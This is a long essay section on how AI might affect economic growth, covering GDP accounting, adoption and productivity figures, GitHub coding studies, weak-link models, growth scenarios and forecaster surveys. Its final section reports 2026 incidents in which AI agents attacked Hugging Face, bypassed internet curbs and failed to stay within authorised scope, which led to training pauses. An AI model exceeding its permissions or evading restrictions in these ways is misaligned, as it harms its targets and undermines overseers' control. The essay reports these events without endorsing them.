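Building data centres counts as investment in GDP, so it can raise growth before the AI they run does. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so 1% of GDP is $300 billion. Suppose spending on American data centres rises by $300 billion in one year, and two-thirds of the extra money goes on imported equipment. Imports don't count as American output, so the extra spending adds about $100 billion to GDP, or a third of a percentage point to that year's growth.

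If spending then stays at the new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year, because growth depends on the change in spending. An investment boom can therefore be AI's first visible effect on GDP without being the lasting rise in growth that counts here as early economic impact. On the same figures, the roughly threefold rise in OpenAI's compute budget, to $50 billion in 2026, is about 0.1% of American GDP, and less after subtracting imports and data centres abroad.

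#### Adoption and productivity

Firms use AI much less than its capabilities would allow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. But a firm counts as a user even if it applies AI to only a few tasks, and to only some instances of each. For example, a law firm might use AI to review one contract in ten.

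Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and assume that people use AI for 10% of the instances of those tasks. Multiplying the two shares implies that AI does, or helps with, only 1.4% of the work.

The effect on productivity also depends on how much AI helps each time. The measure here is total factor productivity, or output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. To a first approximation,

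gain in productivity = labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of instances done with AI × gain per instance.

Labour's share is about 0.6. For the gain per instance, expressed as a logarithm, Korinek and colleagues use values of 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026, which correspond to 35% to 57% more output for the same cost. The total gain since 2024 is then about 0.25% to 0.38%, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity statistics.

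A larger gain per instance could make the result several times larger. One estimate of that gain, based on conversations with Claude, is 1.6, meaning that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they give it. This would raise the total gain to 1.3%, but Korinek and colleagues prefer the lower figures, which come from field trials and leading firms.

GDP shows the least change. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that US growth is still about 2% a year. This is consistent with AI having little economic effect, or with a large effect that has only just begun. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about the labour market, where the effects have been relatively muted even though AI use has grown a lot.

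### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Software is a good place to look for the missing gains because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

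So many programmers now use AI that those who haven't visibly adopted it may still use it privately. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| What the researchers counted | Amount after adoption, relative to what it would otherwise have been |
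|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage from writing code to releasing software. The pattern also holds for each tool the researchers examined in detail. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

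It then shrinks again on the way to consumers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but the difference matters for forecasts because delays in finding good apps should eventually pass.

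The study has other limits. Programmers may adopt AI when they are about to do more work anyway, although similar comparisons for non-AI coding tools help rule this out. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, presumably including the code that AI companies use for research. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that AI writes most of a laboratory's code. If releases on GitHub rise by 30% when the amount of code grows 17-fold, research progress could also rise much less than the amount of code.

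Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. If the two had equal weights and human effort stayed fixed, unlimited AI output at one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%. Their own model has several stages with different weights, but this simpler case shows how a very large gain in one part of a job can add little to the final product.

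### Weak links in the whole economy

The same argument applies to the economy as a whole, where Charles Jones calls the tasks that limit output weak links. Suppose a company has 100 workers, and each product takes one hour to design and one hour to assemble. Half the workers design and half assemble, so they make 50 products an hour. AI then does the design at no cost. At first the company still makes only 50 products an hour, because it has no more assemblers. Once the designers have learned to assemble, it makes 100, and after that better design software can't raise output.

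This is the strictest case, in which tasks can't substitute for each other at all. If customers accept a product with more design and less assembly, the gain is larger. The next table applies the idea to an economy where AI improves half of all tasks. It assumes that workers can move freely to the other half, that human productivity there doesn't change, and that the supply of other equipment keeps pace.

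| Productivity in half of all tasks | Output if tasks can't substitute for each other | Output if the elasticity is 0.25 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 57% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Rises fivefold | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Rises a hundredfold | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Becomes unlimited, so the tasks are free | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |

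The first row uses a gain similar to those in current field trials. If AI with that gain took 15 years to spread to half of all tasks, it would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. The elasticity hardly matters in this row because the economy is limited mainly by how much AI helps with each task. Weak links become important only when AI is far better than it is today.

The last row shows that weak links don't necessarily prevent fast growth. If half of all tasks became free over 15 years, annual growth would be about 4.7 percentage points higher in the strictest case and 9.7 points higher with an elasticity of 0.5. Adding ordinary growth of 2% would bring the total in the second case to about 12%. But the boost would end after 15 years unless AI kept taking on new tasks. Knowledge workers such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff make up about 62% of American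 employment, so AI would have to do 80% of their work for free.

Spending patterns help explain why the boost fades. The economist William Baumol observed that when one industry becomes more productive and its prices fall, people tend to spend a growing share of their income on other things. With an elasticity of 0.5, making half of the economy a hundred times more productive cuts that half's share of spending from 50% to 9%. Making it another 10% more productive would then raise total output by less than 1%.

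In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that this effect can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete, and can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. But AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Jones as saying that if capital replaced all labour, both in making goods and in discovering ideas, there would be increasing returns to inputs that the economy can accumulate. An economy with a few human tasks left can therefore behave very differently from one with none, even if their AI systems are almost equally capable.

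### The case for 4% to 5% growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to explode and think this is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

They suggest thinking first about how rich a country will be in 15 years, and only then about growth rates. Output that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and output that rises tenfold grows by 16.6%. If growth doesn't increase immediately, it must be faster later to reach the same output. For example, an economy that grows by 2% a year for five years has to grow by about 6.1% a year for the next ten to double in 15 years.

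Growth of 4% to 5% would be remarkable by historical standards. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that trend growth in GDP per head has never exceeded 3% a year in the world's leading economy, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. Growth of 4% to 5% is also far above the lowest estimates of AI's effect. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by only 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach GDP growth of 18% a year.

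However, growth has sped up before. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster today than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. Poorer countries have also achieved double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. Their experience shows that workers, factories and institutions can sometimes change fast enough for output to grow by 10% a year. It doesn't show that new technology can arrive that quickly, because these countries could copy technology that already existed.

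Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows such rates for rich countries too. Their argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- automation is fast and covers the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates;
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value;
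- AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively.

#### How necessary the assumptions are

Automation throughout the economy is the most demanding condition. AI will probably affect physical work much later than office work, and the current adoption figures show how far companies have to go even in offices. But if machines did become able to replace workers generally, growth could be very fast without the fifth assumption. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help. Its stock of machines grows at the rate

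sA − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and d is the share that wears out. If s is 0.3, A is 0.5 and d is 0.05, the stock grows by 10% a year. Output approaches the same growth rate even if nobody, human or AI, makes another discovery. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

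Whether people will keep spending on automated goods is harder to judge. Moll and Imas mention scarce physical inputs, jobs too messy to automate, and "relational" goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. Scarce natural resources seem a weak reason to expect slow growth in the next 15 years. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of output below 5% and find no appreciable increase in that share. In their model, full automation can raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold even when a fixed resource has a 5% share. Human services are a more serious obstacle. People may still want other people to provide childcare, sport and religious services even when machines could provide substitutes. If they spend most of their extra income on such services, their spending will shift away from the fast-growing part of the economy, as Baumol's argument predicts.

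The condition about buyers and investment has two parts. The first is investment, which includes the earlier problem of paying for chips. Trammell and Korinek offer some reassurance about this part. In the models they review, fast automation raises the return on capital, and under usual assumptions about saving, investment doesn't fall enough to stop growth from accelerating. But these models assume the second part, that companies can find buyers for what they produce. If most of the gains go to a few owners of capital who neither spend nor invest them quickly, companies could struggle to sell the extra output. This could reduce growth for several years even if it doesn't affect the long run.

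Cyber incidents could also reduce output, but a single incident would not permanently lower its growth rate. An attack that permanently reduced output by 2% would set back an economy growing at 10% a year by less than three months. Growth would stay below 10% year after year only if the damage kept increasing as a share of the economy.

So not all five assumptions are strictly necessary. The strongest reason to expect something closer to 4% or 5% is that automating physical work and reorganising businesses takes time. That reason would be much weaker if capable robots became plentiful within ten years.

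Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a useful test of the most extreme forecasts but a weak test of their own baseline, since they would win even if growth reached 14%.

This position is consistent with late economic impact if AI research becomes fully automated in the next few years. It has little bearing on whether the acceleration in capability needs new hardware. It also doesn't rule out early impact, because growth could rise to 4% while people still do some of the research.

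### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues extend the productivity calculation above into a full model of the American economy to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026. Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, though he and his coauthors state that their views aren't necessarily the company's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and the estimate of how much work AI affects today relies on the company's data. Readers can check how much this matters because the paper lists every input and Anthropic's online version lets them change the values.

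The model calculates growth, wages and jobs from assumptions about how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it. It doesn't forecast AI capability, and the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The upper part of the table shows the main assumptions, and the lower part shows the results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
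| Share of instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity compared with an economy without AI | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
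| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model economy grows by 2% a year without AI, so AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest scenario. In the extreme scenario, growth becomes fast enough that output would double every four and a half years, slightly too slow to meet Christiano's criterion of a four-year doubling. Because both scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Ordinary growth figures for 2026 and 2027 would be only weak evidence against the extreme scenario.

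#### Why GDP can't reveal capability

In the productivity formula, the share of tasks that AI affects is always multiplied by the share of instances done with AI. If AI could help with half of all tasks but people used it only 20% of the time, it would be involved in 10% of the economy's work. The same would be true if AI could help with only 20% of tasks but people used it half the time. If the other inputs were equal, the two economies would have the same GDP, although the first would have far more capable AI.

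When adoption is slow, a capability takeoff may therefore show only partly in economic growth. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people adopted it only as widely as in the modest one, the approximate formula would give a productivity gain of about 5% by 2030, compared with about 14% if adoption also matched the extreme scenario.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to make its way into the economy more slowly (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). This is his own expectation and not a result of Anthropic's economic model, which would work equally well with slow progress and quick adoption.

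#### How the extreme scenario reaches 15%

Higher productivity accounts for less than half of the additional GDP in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. When AI takes over work from people, companies need more computers and other equipment. The GDP gain therefore depends on how easily the economy can supply more capital. The model assumes that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% increase in the rent that capital earns. If it rose by only 1%, GDP would be 21% higher than without AI, rather than 32% higher. If companies could get any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP would be 43% higher.

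This scenario also shows why finding buyers could be a problem. GDP is almost a third larger than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. The model assumes that the economy can still use everything it produces. It leaves out the possibility that unemployment reduces spending and so causes further job losses. If that happened, growth could be slower than the model suggests.

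Other omissions affect growth in the opposite direction. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, so AI can't take over physical work. It also ignores the stimulus from building data centres, as *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, points out. AI indirectly increases research spending in the model, but the resulting ideas don't improve AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The paper states that its model can't produce explosive growth driven by research, so the absence of such growth from the results isn't evidence against it.

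The assumptions may still implicitly include the feedback that the equations omit. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that recursively improves itself, along with very rapid adoption. If so, growth might not reach 15% until around the time AI research is fully automated, or later. The substantial scenario is a more plausible picture of early impact, because it doesn't obviously require AI to do all of its own research. Its 5.4% growth would still exceed the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom.

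### What GDP can miss

Even if GDP growth stays low for years after capability takes off, AI might already have changed people's lives a great deal. Trammell argues that real GDP isn't a reliable measure of prosperity when technology changes what people can buy. The more fundamental problem, in Trammell's view, is how statisticians combine the quantities of different goods. GDP is more often criticized for omitting free services and unpaid work at home, but Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle correct for those omissions.

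Real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each:

growth in real consumption = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity).

If people spend 20% of their money on a good and its quantity rises by 1%, real consumption rises by 0.2%. This calculation works well if everyone has the same tastes and would divide their spending in the same proportions at any income. The second condition doesn't hold, because richer people spend a smaller share of their income on basic food.

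A new good can make people better off and still lower measured growth. Suppose people consume only food, and the quantity of food grows by 2% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, an example Trammell uses, and people choose to spend half their money on concerts. If food continues to grow by 2% a year and concerts grow by 1%, measured growth falls to 1.5%. People are better off, because they could have kept spending all their money on food and preferred not to.

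AI could lead to a cure for a common disease, one that people would give half their income for. If the cure were cheap and the number of treatments then grew no faster than other consumption, the cure would do little to raise measured growth. Measured growth might be 3% a year even in a decade when several major diseases ended.

GDP usually seems a good measure of prosperity because it matches people's intuitions when they compare countries, or one country at different times. But Trammell points out that this doesn't show that GDP would be higher in the better of two possible technological futures, which is the kind of comparison AI forecasts involve. Forecasts of 4% and 15% growth might describe futures with different products, and AI needn't have done more for people in the one with faster growth.

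The error can also go the other way. Trammell expects that once robots can do general work and build more robots, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other. His argument gives no reason to raise or lower a forecast of GDP growth by any particular amount. But it makes a late rise in GDP weaker evidence that AI was late to affect people's lives, and it makes direct measures more valuable, such as how much work people hand over to AI or how many patients receive treatments that didn't exist before.

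GDP is still useful for judging whether companies can pay for new hardware, because it measures what people spend. A cure that people value enormously but buy at a low price brings its developer little money for chips.

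## What surveyed forecasters believe about capability and growth together

A model can show that two answers are compatible, but not whether anyone believes both. Most surveys don't show this either, because they ask about one thing at a time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, experts give 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives at all, but we can't infer from that date how fast they expect the economy to grow. Surveys are more useful if they ask the same people how capable AI will become and what would happen if it became that capable.

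### Three capability scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey took about eight hours on average.

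Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

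An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to full automation of AI research by 2030.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% on average, and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents disagreed widely, mostly with others in their own group. The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers.

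| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

### Growth in each scenario

Respondents also forecast annual US GDP growth, both overall and under each scenario. For 2025–2029, the median economist expects 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The next table compares the groups' median forecasts.

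| | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, forecasters expect growth to rise early and then rise further. Growth is already above its usual rate before 2030, and the last column describes an economy that has had such AI for at least 15 years. AI experts expect more of the effect to come late than economists do, but no group's median is close to 10%. Still, even a difference of one percentage point compounds over time. On the economists' figures, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

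Economists' forecasts of AI use help explain these modest numbers. In the rapid scenario, they expect AI to assist with 24% of work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 62% in 2050. They are imagining that AI beats people at most tasks but that people and firms take decades to learn to use it, so impact takeoff would be far slower than capability takeoff.

### Where the disagreement about growth comes from

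Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will be or about how the same AI would affect growth. Karger and colleagues separate these two sources of disagreement by dividing up the total variance in economists' forecasts, which also includes each economist's own uncertainty.

| Source of variance in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
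| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance for 2025–2029, and only 0.3 percentage points of that concern capability. The other 98% or so of the disagreement is about how much growth a given level of capability would bring. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, but nearly all of that share comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

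Economists' overall growth forecasts depend little on how likely they think the rapid scenario is. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and about 2.3% otherwise. If one gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. The middle half of economists' forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

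The method somewhat understates disagreement about capability. It treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, it counts their disagreement as one about economics. From the medians and ranges above, I estimate very roughly that correcting this would move 2 of the 16 points. Respondents may also have pictured different AI when they read the same description.

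The result also depends on economists expecting similar growth in every scenario. If they all expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, the same two probabilities would produce forecasts 1.7 points apart. So the survey shows only that these economists think capability has a limited effect on growth. In February 2026, members of a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts, which fits this reading.

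### What forecasters expect from faster AI research

In a smaller survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters directly whether effective compute would start to grow three times as fast. This would mean that in some two-year period before 2029, it grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

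The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate. Survey evidence on the role of hardware is rare, and this evidence favours software as the source of any sudden acceleration. It doesn't show that respondents expected software to keep accelerating if the chip supply stopped growing.

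The two groups' forecasts were closer when respondents assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Experts then gave a median of 20.5% and superforecasters 18%. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The surveyed experts' answer is roughly in line with the 60% chance in Forethought's simulation.

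Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts mostly thought that such an acceleration would mean AI with general human abilities, which would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AI that capable, and they doubted that such AI would transform energy use because they expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

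As in the larger survey, people with roughly similar views on capability can disagree about its consequences. But energy use is only a proxy for economic growth, and there were so few respondents that a couple of different answers could change the medians.

### AI insiders and economists

Forecasts in public debate vary much more than those in the larger survey. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, growth reaches 18% and 30% a year.

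The forecasts at the two extremes describe very different AI. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Saving 27% of labour costs on those tasks cuts the economy's total labour costs by about 1.2%. Labour is only part of total costs, so productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. In Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth, AI takes over every task within 20 years.

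Cunningham concludes that forecasters disagree about AI and not about economics, while the survey found the opposite. Both can be right because they compare different things. Published forecasts start from different assumptions about what AI can do, and those assumptions explain most of their very wide range. The survey asked respondents to assume the same AI capabilities, and AI experts still expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for economists. This disagreement about economics is far smaller than the range of published forecasts.

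That range also exaggerates how much people disagree. Ege Erdil, who led the work on *GATE*, says he doesn't personally predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years, even though the model can produce it. At the low end, the agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them share inputs. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank use Acemoglu's method in their forecasts for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model shares his assumption that companies will automate 23% of the tasks that AI could do.

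#### How each side explains the gap

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap largely to weak links, which economists see as serious limits on growth. His example is a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

The economists in the survey most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that mass unemployment or social unrest could reduce growth in the rapid scenario. Moll and Imas rely on similar obstacles in their case for 4% to 5%.

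People who work on AI answer that this technology is different. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says adoption has been extraordinarily fast so far and the obstacles people expected don't seem to exist in practice. The speakers also joke that economists will call them insane for thinking growth could reach 10% a year by 2035, and that AI people will call them insane for not predicting more.

Both sides extrapolate from evidence that may not apply. The decades of delay that followed electrification are a doubtful guide, because the AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the work of redesigning a factory and training its staff, which electricity couldn't. But fast adoption today mostly means that many people use AI for a few tasks, which is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

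Karger and colleagues suggest two more reasons why their respondents' forecasts were so moderate. The survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have anchored people's forecasts to it. The most optimistic people in the industry may also imagine progress well beyond the rapid scenario. The AI experts in the sample gave that scenario about the same probability as economists did, so the most vocal people in the industry may not be typical of it.

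Economists are also far from confident. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their own uncertainty accounts for over 80% of the variance in their growth forecasts, and that hundreds of them have admitted to having little to guide them on AI.

### What the surveys leave out

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The 69 economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in interest in AI.

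Each scenario also combines cognitive progress with progress in robotics, which leaves out an important possibility, that a software-only takeoff could produce brilliant AI researchers long before capable robots. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster cognitive progress and slower robotics, but nobody asked them to forecast growth in that case. The survey also specifies capability at only one date. Someone who expects the rapid scenario by 2030 might expect a gradual climb or a leap in the final year, so the answers contain almost no information about takeoff speed.

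The closest question to hardware was about electricity. Economists expect AI to use 2.3% of American electricity in 2030 in the slow scenario and 7.4% in the rapid one. They evidently associate faster progress with many more chips, but the chips could be a cause of that progress or a result of it. We can't place respondents in the table of eight combinations until a survey has them forecast capability with the stock of chips held fixed, and then economic growth from the same AI.

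### Technical speed and calendar speed

The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assume the fastest progress that is technically feasible, whereas Karger's respondents gave probabilities for what will actually happen, including any delays that people choose. Someone could therefore accept a forecast of full automation in 2028 and still give the rapid scenario a low probability for 2030.

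Events in 2026 illustrated this difference. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models, along with their evaluation and use (Press Trust of India 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

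A pause of a given length prevents more progress when AI is improving faster. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a two-week pause prevents about a ninth of a doubling. In the median case of Forethought's simulation, software doubles every 11 days just after full automation, so the same pause would prevent more than one doubling. These figures assume that the pause stops all progress, but in practice rivals may carry on. Chip factories may also keep producing, so a long pause could create a hardware overhang.

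Pausing training and withholding a finished model have opposite effects on the timing of economic impact. While training is paused, businesses can keep adopting the AI they already have, so more of the economic effect comes before full automation. A company that withholds a model may still use it for research while customers wait, so capability moves further ahead of the economy. The company also gives up revenue it could have spent on chips. OpenAI's September pause covered both training and using its best models, so it would have slowed automated research too.

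The survey closed in February, before leading companies stopped training runs or withheld a model for these reasons in 2026. Respondents could still have allowed for such decisions in their forecasts.
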